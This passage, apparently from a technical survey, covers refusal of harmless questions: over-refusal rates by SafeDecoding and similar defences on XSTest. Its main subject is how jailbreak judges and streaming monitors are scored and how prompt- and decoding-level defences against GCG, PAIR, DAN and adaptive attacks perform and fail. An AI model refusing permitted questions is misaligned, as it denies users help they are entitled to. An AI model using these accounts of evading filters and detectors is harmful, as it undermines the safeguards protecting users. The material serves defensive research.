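Human readers would not necessarily resolve the question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges with human labels of "failed", "partially successful" and "successful", and counts the last two as successes. If people labelled the bakery reply partially successful, this method would count the rubric's verdict of "safe" as an error.

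### Errors that change the results

Attacks often make a model produce garbled text, especially when they use machine-optimised strings. Garbled text contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching counts it as a success. Wertheizer and colleagues screen it out before any other judging. Their program treats an attack as failed if, for example, the answer repeats a sentence three times, takes more than 30% of its words from the attack string, or has too few common words such as "the" and "of". Under a separate rule, an answer that complies first and refuses afterwards counts as a successful attack if enough coherent harmful text comes before the refusal. The bakery reply refuses first and complies afterwards, so this rule wouldn't apply to it.

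Garbling can also make a defence look better than it is on harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that alters a model's internal processing of harmful content, on Llama-3-8B. They used 1,320 harmless requests designed to provoke over-refusal. The refusal rate fell from 66.0% to 17.4%, which looks like a great improvement, but 77.1% of the answers were gibberish. At most 22.9% can have been of any use. The problem was smaller on another model, Mistral-7B, where 22.1% of answers were garbled. (Circuit Breakers was a rival to the researchers' own defence, and they had retrained it themselves from the published recipe.)

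Models with the AnchorRep defence sometimes gave fluent but empty answers to harmful requests, confidently describing products that don't exist. Automatic judges flagged some of these answers as harmful, and Wertheizer and colleagues read the answers and overturned the flags. Because they checked only flagged answers, their review could lower the attack success rate but not raise it. In the main test, it lowered the rate by only about one percentage point.

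Judge errors matter most when an attacker gets many attempts and one success is enough. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one in 50 attempts, even if the model never writes anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for such errors by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. A reported rate of 90% with a precision of 0.3 drops to 27%, while a rate of 60% with a precision of 0.8 drops to 48%. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction. That attack draws many samples and keeps any that the judge flags. Luo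 and Han's results, which allow eighty attempts per request, may be inflated for the same reason.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. The paper replaces the single verdict with a series of simpler tasks for a language model, which avoids false successes but misses some real ones. Its experiments used only small models as judges and targets, so larger judges may make less severe errors. Some judges refuse to assess harmful text, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* runs most of the judges it compares on a model without refusal training.

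### Scoring an answer that isn't finished

All these judges were made for finished answers. A streaming monitor has to label an answer earlier, when even a careful human reader may not know the right label. Suppose the chatbot has written "Certainly! The secret of our lemon cake is". The next words could reveal the secret ingredient, or they could be "safe with our baker", which leaks nothing.

A label for a partial answer can describe either of two quantities. Harm so far is the harm in the text that already exists. Expected harm is the average harm of the finished answer over all the ways in which the model might continue:

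expected harm at step t = E[ H(y) | x, y_≤t ]

where H(y) is the harm of the complete answer y, x is the prompt and y_≤t is the text up to and including token t. In the earlier bakery figures, the harm so far is zero after the word "Certainly", but the recipe follows with probability 0.95. After "Sorry", the harm so far is also zero and the probability is 0.02.

Harm so far can be judged from the text alone, but expected harm also depends on which model is writing. After recovery training, the same "Certainly" led to the recipe only 10% of the time, so an expected-harm label that was right for the original chatbot would be wrong for the retrained one. A monitor that acts on expected harm can stop the answer before anything leaks, but it will sometimes cut off an answer that would have turned out harmless. Its forecast can also fail, as it would after the first sentence of the vague reply,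 when nothing suggests that the chatbot is about to comply. A monitor that waits for harm to appear will let some of the recipe reach the customer's screen.

Training data usually has one label for a whole exchange, and the easiest approach is to copy it to every token. Cunningham and colleagues explain why this misleads a probe, which has to make a prediction at each token. Suppose two exchanges share the same harmless opening, but one later turns harmful. During the opening, the usual training formula penalises the probe by −log(p) for the harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for the other, where p is its predicted probability of harm. The total is smallest at p = 0.5, so the probe learns to give a harmless opening a 50% probability of harm. More generally, p moves towards the share of exchanges with that opening that end badly. The probe therefore learns to predict whether an exchange will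 turn harmful, even if its designers wanted it to detect whether harm has already appeared.

They solve this by giving tokens unequal weight in training. They average the probe's harm score at each token over the latest 16 tokens, then turn these averages into weights with softmax, the formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. For averages of −3, −2 and 4 at three points in a harmful answer, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so treating the first two points as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's training loss. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight. This is appropriate because a single flag would cut the answer off. The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and it did best with both. Other systems, described in later sections, learn a score for each token, as the Streaming Content Monitor does,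 or forecast how the answer will end.

Tests of monitors have the same difficulty. When Cunningham and colleagues tested monitors on recorded jailbreaks, they applied the rubric to the whole answer but counted an attack as stopped if the monitor raised a flag at any point. If the flag came after the answer had met six of the eight criteria, the attack would still count as stopped, although the user would already have seen more than enough to pass the threshold of four. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. Applying the rubric only to the text before the flag would avoid the problem.

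### Rating the jailbreak instead of the answer

A judge scores a leaked recipe the same whether the attacker copied one sentence from a website or spent a month on the attack. Companies need to know the difference to decide which jailbreak to fix first. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for this purpose. It resembles CVSS, the standard system for rating security flaws in software, and covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each with a grade from 0 to 3.

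| Component | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than tools or models that attackers already have | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
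| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and together they give an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other grades can move the result. For example, criminals already sell attacks that flood a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that produces an ordinary one gets a 0 for capability gain, however easy the jailbreak is to use. A 0 means that ordinary policies and security ratings can deal with the jailbreak, which may still be harmful.

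Like Anthropic's rubric rule, the framework measures harm against a reference point, but its reference point changes as freely available tools improve. A jailbreak that earns a 2 for capability gain today might earn a 0 in two years, so grades from different years are not directly comparable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity framework when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

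## Defences that inspect or alter the prompt, 2023 to 2025

Several groups proposed prompt-level defences within three months of GCG's publication in July 2023. These defences need no access to the model's internals, so they can also be used with closed models. Most rely on two weaknesses of GCG's strings that plain-English instructions don't share. The strings are very improbable as text, and they usually stop working when a few characters change.

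### Detecting improbable text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt X of n tokens, its logarithm is:

log perplexity(X) = −(1/n) × sum over i of log p(x_i | x_<i)

where p(x_i | x_<i) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity filter blocks a prompt if this value exceeds a threshold T.

Suppose a customer sends the bakery's chatbot a question of 16 tokens, and the model gives half of them a probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.25. The formula gives 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. Four gibberish tokens with a probability of 0.001 each have a perplexity of 1,000 on their own, but adding them to the end of the question raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only to about 9, because the average includes the 16 ordinary tokens. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring each short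 stretch of the prompt separately and blocking the prompt if any stretch is too improbable.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested simple and windowed perplexity filters on five small open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so the filters let every plain harmful request in that set through and could only catch what an attacker had added. Without a filter, GCG strings succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 96% on Guanaco-7B, but at most 1% of the attacked prompts passed the simple filter on any model, and none passed the windowed one.

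Jain and colleagues then added low perplexity as a second goal of the search. With a small weight on this goal, almost all the strings passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the strings stopped working as jailbreaks. Shortening them from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's average success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed a ten-token window from 17% to 32%. The researchers concluded that the search methods of the time could not easily meet both goals, and warned that better ones might.

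The filter also blocked harmless prompts. Averaged over the five models, the simple version blocked 6.3% of prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, and the windowed version blocked 8.9%. With Guanaco, the windowed version blocked 16%. The researchers considered it untenable to block about one in ten harmless prompts.

A later method, *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025), replaces the threshold with a trained classifier. It splits the prompt into segments of roughly a sentence each, and a small language model, BERT, labels each segment as ordinary text or as part of an attack string. If BERT flags a single segment between two ordinary ones, the program treats the flag as an error and keeps the segment. It deletes the other flagged segments and passes the rest of the prompt to the chatbot, or it can raise a warning instead.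 To train the classifier, Khachaturov and Mullins attached about 419,000 attack strings to harmless instructions. The strings came from GCG and from models trained to imitate it.

In their main test, an attacker tried 20 strings per request and needed only one to work. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers.

| Model and version of the attack | Attack success rate without the filter | With the filter |
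|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, newer attack | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, newer attack | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's abstract claims a reduction to below 4%, which the GPT-3.5 result contradicts. In one failure on that model, the filter left two ordinary-looking words of the string in place, which was enough to make the model comply. The filter did better than a perplexity threshold would have against two techniques designed to evade such thresholds, cutting their success rate on GPT-3.5 from about 80% to 16–18% on a sample of 50 requests.

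The filter had little effect on harmless use in most tests. Scores on a set of mathematics problems changed by 1% or less, but scores on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 3.9% and 5.1% on two open models. The two small models that make up the filter need 1.7 GB of memory. However, Khachaturov and Mullins tested no attack aimed at their classifier, and they acknowledge that it may miss attacks written by hand.

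Both kinds of detector look for text that ordinary users are unlikely to write, so they would probably miss a customer's request for a cheerful opening. AutoDAN's readable jailbreaks pass perplexity filters for the same reason.

### Rewording and misspelling

A defender can also try to break an attack without detecting it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it. The paraphrase usually kept the request and dropped the adversarial string.

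| Model | Attack success rate with GCG | With GCG, after paraphrasing | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing returned Vicuna and Guanaco roughly to their behaviour without an attack. It did little for Alpaca, which complies with almost all harmful requests even when they are plain, meaning sent without an attack. Alpaca's attack success rate fell slightly below its rate on plain requests because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt. Adversarial Suffix Filtering also depends on the target model refusing plain harmful requests, and Khachaturov and Mullins left Vicuna out of their tests because it gave harmful answers to 53.5% of them.

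A readable instruction works through its meaning, which a good paraphraser preserves. "Please start your answer in a cheerful way" has the same effect as the customer's original sentence. A paraphraser that dropped such instructions would also spoil harmless prompts, many of which say how the answer should look. Even without dropping instructions, paraphrasing lowered quality on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. When asked to paraphrase an instruction, ChatGPT sometimes answered it instead.

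An attacker with full access to the paraphraser can also attack the paraphraser itself. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an attack string. They expected this to be much harder when the attacker can't see the paraphraser's internals.

Retokenisation, a milder change, keeps the words but splits them into smaller tokens, so "butter" might reach the model as "but" and "ter". At the best setting, this lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but gave no protection on Falcon-7B. It also raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspected that refusal training had covered only normally tokenised text, an explanation that resembles the "mismatched generalization" Wei and colleagues described.

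Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, change characters instead. Their program makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters q% of the characters in each, either by inserting new ones, by swapping scattered characters for random ones, or by overwriting one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer. If more than half the answers are harmful, the program returns one of the harmful ones. Otherwise, it returns a safe one. If α is the chance that a single altered copy gets a safe answer, the chance that the whole procedure returns a safe answer is:

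P(safe) = sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

for an even N, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the result is 99.4%. With α = 0.3, it is only 15%, half the chance for a single copy. The vote strengthens whatever usually happens to one copy, so it helps only if a few changed characters usually break the attack.

Random character changes usually break GCG's strings. Robey and colleagues derived a guarantee from this by assuming that a string fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and calculating α from k, q and the lengths of the prompt and the string. The guarantee holds only if that assumption does. A misspelled instruction such as "opem your reply cheerfuly" is still clear, so it doesn't meet the assumption for any small k.

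Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna-13B and 51% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. SmoothLLM with swapped characters and more than six copies reduced both rates to below 1%. Both sets of rates come from a judge that searched for refusal phrases. In a separate comparison, Robey and colleagues tested PAIR, an automated attack that produces readable prompts. The table shows attack success rates, with SmoothLLM set to ten copies and 5% of characters changed.

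| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

The perplexity filter stopped almost all the GCG attacks but hardly any of PAIR's on Vicuna. It stopped many more of PAIR's attacks on GPT-3.5, so many of those prompts must have been unusual text. SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. Small changes to a prompt can disrupt some readable attacks, but far less reliably than unreadable ones like GCG's. PAIR can reword the whole prompt, so its results are only an approximate guide to how these defences handle added instructions that leave the request intact.

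Robey and colleagues also optimised strings against an approximation of SmoothLLM, because GCG can't work on the real procedure directly. The new strings did no better than ordinary GCG strings. This is useful evidence about GCG, but it doesn't show how well other attack methods would do.

The price is a loss of quality and N answers for every prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama-2's score fell from 76.7% to 62.1% with ten copies and 5% of characters swapped. Overwriting a patch was gentler, at 67.0%, but protected less well. Heavy changes also produced false successes, because the phrase-matching judge counted the model's complaints about unrelated words and symbols as jailbreaks. (SmoothLLM's scores in a 2026 comparison appear with the newer monitors.)

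*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to reduce the loss of quality by replacing the misspelled copies with rewordings that keep the meaning. A trained component chooses among several kinds of rewording. In the paper's own tests on three models and three attacks, this method gave the best balance between protection and usefulness. As with the paraphraser, a rewording that preserves the request may also preserve the added instruction.

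### A guarantee for short additions

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a defence that checks for a harmful request hidden in a longer prompt. It uses a safety filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. The program runs the filter on the whole prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter after each erasure, until it has erased d tokens. If the filter labels any version as harmful, the program blocks the prompt.

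Suppose the bakery's filter flags "Give me the lemon cake recipe", but fails to flag the same request with six extra tokens at the end. With d = 20, the program reaches the original request after six erasures, and the filter flags it. The content of the six tokens makes no difference. For any harmful request P and any added text a of at most d tokens:

P(program blocks P + a) ≥ P(filter flags P)

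Researchers can therefore measure the guarantee by testing the filter on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. The share it flags is the certified detection rate. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by instructing Llama 2 to classify prompts, and it flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. They built the other by training DistilBERT, a much smaller model, and it flagged all 120 of its test requests.

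The DistilBERT filter alone gave no such protection. When the researchers adapted GCG to attack it directly, 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

Unlike a perplexity filter, erase-and-check also covers readable instructions if they are short. With d = 20, the guarantee covers an added sentence of 15 tokens but not one of 40. It also doesn't cover requests that the attacker has reworded, because erasing tokens can't restore the original wording, or requests that the filter would miss without any attack. The 100% figure comes from the same collection of requests that supplied the filter's training data, so other harmful requests could be harder to recognise. Even for similar requests, no misses among 120 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%.

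Text added somewhere other than the end of the prompt requires more checks. If the attacker adds one continuous block of up to d tokens to a prompt of n tokens, the number of versions to check grows roughly with n × d. If the attacker can scatter up to d tokens throughout the prompt, it grows roughly with n^d. With DistilBERT, checking for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

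More checks also mean more chances to block a harmless prompt. If a customer asks, "Can I have the lemon cake recipe book?" and the program erases the end of the question, what remains looks like a request for the recipe. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block about 10% of harmless prompts. For text added at the end, the measured rates were much lower, at no more than about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. One reason is that the researchers had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. However, ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts, and real customers may write less predictably.

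Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It detected more than 90% of GCG attacks and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

### Reminders and attackers who adapt

The simplest way for a defender to alter a prompt is to add an instruction. The survey *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the "self-reminder", an instruction that reminds the model of its rules. Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2023 against jailbreaks that use role-play. According to the survey, such basic methods may not stop more sophisticated attacks.

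A reminder and the attacker's instruction both influence the same answer. In the bakery example, the customer's sentence raised the chance of a leak to 63%. Suppose a reminder changes the probabilities of the answer opening with "Sorry", "Certainly" or something else to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The chance of a leak then falls to about 25%. But the attacker can write another sentence, and nothing in the model guarantees that the bakery's text will outweigh it.

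Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) optimises the reminder against known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested it and eleven other defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, designed attacks for each defence with a large computing budget. An attack that trains a language model to write better prompts by rewarding it for success worked against RPO 98% of the time. Another, based on gradients, the mathematical signals GCG also uses, worked 96% of the time. The same kinds of attack worked with and without the reminder.

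Two other defences that rely on added text did no better against prompt injection, where the attack is placed in untrusted material. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors, again on prompt injection. Their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could have caught them only by blocking many more harmless texts. This problem may be less severe for jailbreaks, because the purpose of a request for a dangerous recipe is often clear, whereas an injected instruction to delete a file can be ordinary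 in another context. The attackers also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real service could withhold.

The twelve defences did not include perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check or Adversarial Suffix Filtering, so these results don't refute them directly. But they weaken one reason for optimism about perplexity filters, Jain and colleagues' finding that GCG struggled to produce text that was both effective and fluent. An attack that uses a language model to write its prompts produces fluent text from the start, so a perplexity filter would probably hinder it very little. Human attackers can also write fluent prompts. In a competition, more than 500 participants collectively broke every defence in a selected set of tests, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

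### Filters as one layer

Defenders reply that most attackers are less determined than this. Someone who copies a GCG string from the internet will probably fail against a windowed perplexity filter. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but don't consider them sufficient. Their tests deliberately ignored the resources an attack requires, while Jain and colleagues argue that making attacks require more resources is itself valuable. Robey and colleagues estimate that finding one GCG string takes about 256,000 queries and at least 90 minutes on a powerful processor. SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 queries to defend against it, though an attacker can reuse a string that works.

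A filter also does less damage if it doesn't block everything it flags. Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defence, such as the paraphraser. If the windowed filter flags 8.9% of harmless prompts and paraphrasing makes those answers about 10% worse, the average loss across all harmless prompts is about 0.9%. Khachaturov and Mullins likewise propose their filter as a quick first check that sends suspicious prompts to defences that are slower and need more computation.

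How much protection a second filter adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same fluent instructions. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also defeated combinations of several guardrails, so adding more detectors of the same kind may do little against an attacker who adapts.

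## Defences that change which word comes next, 2024 to 2025

Decoding-level defences leave the attack in the prompt and are meant to undo its effect, which is to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A prompt filter, by contrast, has to detect the attack before the model has written anything.

### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues looked at the candidates for the next token while several models were under attack. A GCG string made "Sure" by far the most likely first word for Vicuna-7B, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin refusals, were still among the top tokens. A defence could therefore restore the refusal by reordering the candidates the model already had.

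SafeDecoding uses a second copy of the model, called the expert, to find which candidate words to make more likely. The researchers collected 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, had the original model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that explicitly refused. Fine-tuning the expert on these answers, at most 72 of them, took less than a minute. They used the model's own refusals because public training data tends to change how a model begins its answers, and the two models might then share few sensible candidates.

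When a user sends a prompt, both models rank every possible next token. The program takes the top k tokens from each list, where k is the smallest number that gives the two lists at least c tokens in common. Only the shared tokens stay in the running. The original model's list should keep the answer useful, and the expert's list should keep it safe. Each shared token x then gets a score:

score(x) = p(x) + α × (p′(x) − p(x))

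where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the models agree about a token, its score is simply p. With α = 1, the score equals the expert's probability. The tests used α = 3, which goes well beyond the expert's own preference.

Suppose the bakery's customer adds the sentence about a cheerful opening, and the program needs three shared candidates (c = 3). All the figures are invented.

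| First word | Original model | Expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0.60 | 0.04 | −1.08 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| "Of" | 0.05 | 0.01 | Not shared |
| "I" | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| "As" | 0.01 | 0.02 | Not shared |

The top three words of each model have only "Certainly" and "Sorry" in common. The top four also share "I", so the search stops at k = 4. "Sorry" now has the highest score. In the main tests the program always picked the top token, so here the chatbot says "Sorry" every time. In the earlier bakery figures, the recipe follows "Sorry" in 2% of cases. Without the defence, the program would always pick "Certainly", and the recipe would follow in 95% of cases.

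A program that draws tokens at random has to turn the scores back into probabilities. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) mentions softmax as one way to do this. Softmax would give "Sorry" 78%, "I" 17% and "Certainly" 4%, so the harmful opening, "Certainly", would be unlikely but still possible. Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded somewhat more often when the program drew from a wider range of tokens.

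SafeDecoding repeats the procedure for the second token and then stops, leaving the original model to write the rest. Steering every token would slow the model down and could make it too cautious with ordinary users. Stopping early relies on shallow refusal, meaning that the opening of a response largely decides what follows. Attackers exploit the same weakness.

### How well SafeDecoding worked

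The original tests used six attacks against five open models of about seven billion parameters each. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and three that used ready-made or partly automated prompts. The table averages the results over all six attacks. The harm rating is GPT-4's score from 1 to 5.

| Model | Attack success rate, no defence | With SafeDecoding | Harm rating, no defence | With SafeDecoding |
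|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 83.2% | 3.7% | 4.29 | 1.21 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.3% | 0.7% | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Guanaco-7B | 84.5% | 9.3% | 3.99 | 1.85 |
| Falcon-7B | 81.7% | 5.8% | 3.37 | 1.20 |
| Dolphin-Llama-2-7B | 92.3% | 56.2% | 3.71 | 2.87 |

The success rates come from searching the responses for refusal phrases, which is a poor way to test a defence that works by producing those phrases. The harm ratings are more informative, and they also fall on all five models.

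Answers to harmless requests changed little. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generating answers took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2. The expert on its own scored only 3.46 on Vicuna, because it also refused harmless requests. It was also slightly less safe, as PAIR succeeded against it 18% of the time, compared with 4% against SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding is probably safer because its formula exaggerates the difference between the two models.

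Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct defended by SafeDecoding, and judged the answers with GPT-5-mini and a manual check. The attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time on average, with individual rates from 0% to 44%. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) tested SafeDecoding with the original settings on requests for adult content, and found that it kept the model helpful but made it only slightly safer.

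### Choosing again at every token

Root Defence Strategies (RDS), the method of Zeng and colleagues, keeps working until the answer ends. It uses a small classifier that reads the model's activations at its top layer. The researchers trained the classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. It subtracts the average activation u from the current one, h, keeps only the few directions V in which the activations vary most, and computes a weighted sum:

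score = W · Vᵀ(h − u) + b

Training sets the weights W and the constant b so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. The classifier was almost perfect on ordinary requests but did much worse on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. A harmful XSTest question scored higher than a harmless one 65% of the time with Llama-2 and 71% of the time with Vicuna-7B, compared with 50% for random guessing.

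A classifier trained on requests doesn't necessarily work on answers, so Zeng and colleagues first ran a pilot study on five models. They scored the first eight tokens and the last token of each answer. No fixed boundary separated harmful tokens from harmless ones, as some tokens from refusals were classified as harmful and some from answers that complied as harmless. The relative scores were more useful, because among answers to harmful requests, refusals tended to score higher than answers that complied.

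This is the reverse of what the classifier's training would suggest, probably because the score reflects whether the model is treating the request as harmful. A model that is refusing still treats it as harmful, while the activations of a model that has begun to help look like those for any ordinary request. RDS therefore picks the candidate with the highest score, although the paper calls this a "harmful score" and describes the method as preferring less harmful tokens.

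Suppose the bakery's chatbot has written "Our secret ingredient is", and the three most likely next words are "cardamom" with probability 0.70, "fresh" with 0.20 and "not" with 0.05. If their classifier scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.9, RDS picks "not", and the sentence can end "not something we share". In a similar example from the paper, a model asked how to steal a car begins "The best way of stealing a car is" and continues "not advisable".

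To score a candidate, RDS needs the activations the model would have after writing it. Running the whole model for every candidate cut Vicuna-7B's speed from 41.7 to 21.3 tokens per second. Zeng and colleagues replaced most of this work with a small network that predicts the next activations from the current ones and the candidate. They took the idea from speculative decoding, in which a fast component drafts several tokens and the full model checks them. The speed rose to 73.2 tokens per second, faster than with no defence. But an undefended model could also use speculative decoding, so this doesn't show that the safety check adds no time. The paper's equations also include no step in which the full model checks the draft.

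The next table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, averaged over three test sets, and how often they refused harmless XSTest questions. Llama Guard judged the answers to harmful requests, and a phrase search counted the refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests answered: no defence | SafeDecoding | RDS | XSTest questions refused: no defence | SafeDecoding | RDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
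| Vicuna-7B | 42.3% | 7.0% | 5.3% | 4% | 64% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 28.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 20% | 72% | 12% |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 60% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 96% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 64% | 12% |

RDS was about as safe as SafeDecoding here and refused far fewer harmless questions. However, none of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, so the table gives no direct evidence about appended-instruction attacks. Three of the five models also refused nearly all of these requests anyway. The phrase search may have missed some of RDS's refusals of harmless questions. For example, "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable" contains no stock refusal phrase, so a similar reply to a question about a video game would have counted as an answer.

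### Searching ahead

RDS never takes back a token once it has chosen it. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, tries out whole phrases before committing to one. The model drafts several continuations of the answer, then judges, when prompted, whether the text so far is harmful or harmless. A verdict of "harmless" scores 1 and "harmful" scores −1. RAIN repeats the check with the two options swapped, in case the model tends to pick the first one, and averages the results. It then goes back to the starting point and explores again, favouring continuations with good scores, high probabilities and few earlier visits. After enough rounds, it commits to a phrase and repeats the search from there.

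RAIN requires no training. It was tested on LLaMA-30B, a model without refusal training, using conversations designed to test helpfulness and harmlessness. It raised the share of harmless answers from 82% to 97%, and the answers stayed as helpful as before.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, compared their own defence with RAIN on Qwen2.5-72B. RAIN cut the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 8.3% and took 24% more time. Its effect varied widely between attacks. The success rate of an automated random search fell from 83% to 0%, but that of "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which rely on role-play, fell only from 42.8% to 39.7%. Yin and colleagues studied defenders who cannot access the internals of the decoding process, so their version of RAIN may be simpler than the original.

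### Steering a large model with two small ones

SafeDecoding needs a fine-tuned copy of the model it protects, which is expensive for a large model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, fine-tuned a small model instead, on 36 harmful requests with refusals and 18 harmless ones with ordinary answers. The difference between the small model before and after this training then shows which tokens to favour in the large model. The method adds this difference to the large model's token scores before the softmax step:

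new score = z_large + α_t × (z_expert − z_base)

The strength α_t changes from token to token:

α_t = 10 × (1 − e^(−10·d)) × e^(−0.05·(t − 1))

Here t is the position in the answer, and d measures how much the two small models disagree about a fixed list of words, mostly ones typical of refusals. If d is 0.5 at the first token, α is about 9.9. If d is only 0.01, as it might be for a question about opening hours, α is about 1. The last factor makes the steering fade as the answer goes on, so at the 41st token the same disagreement of 0.5 gives an α of only 1.3.

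The small models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the large ones had up to 72 billion. Three of the four large models were versions without refusal training, marked "uncensored" below. Wang, Liu and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over seven attacks and reported results for the DAN prompts separately.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding | DAN, no defence | DAN, SecDecoding |
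|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% | 85% | 28% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% | 93% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama-3-70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% | 97% | 44% |

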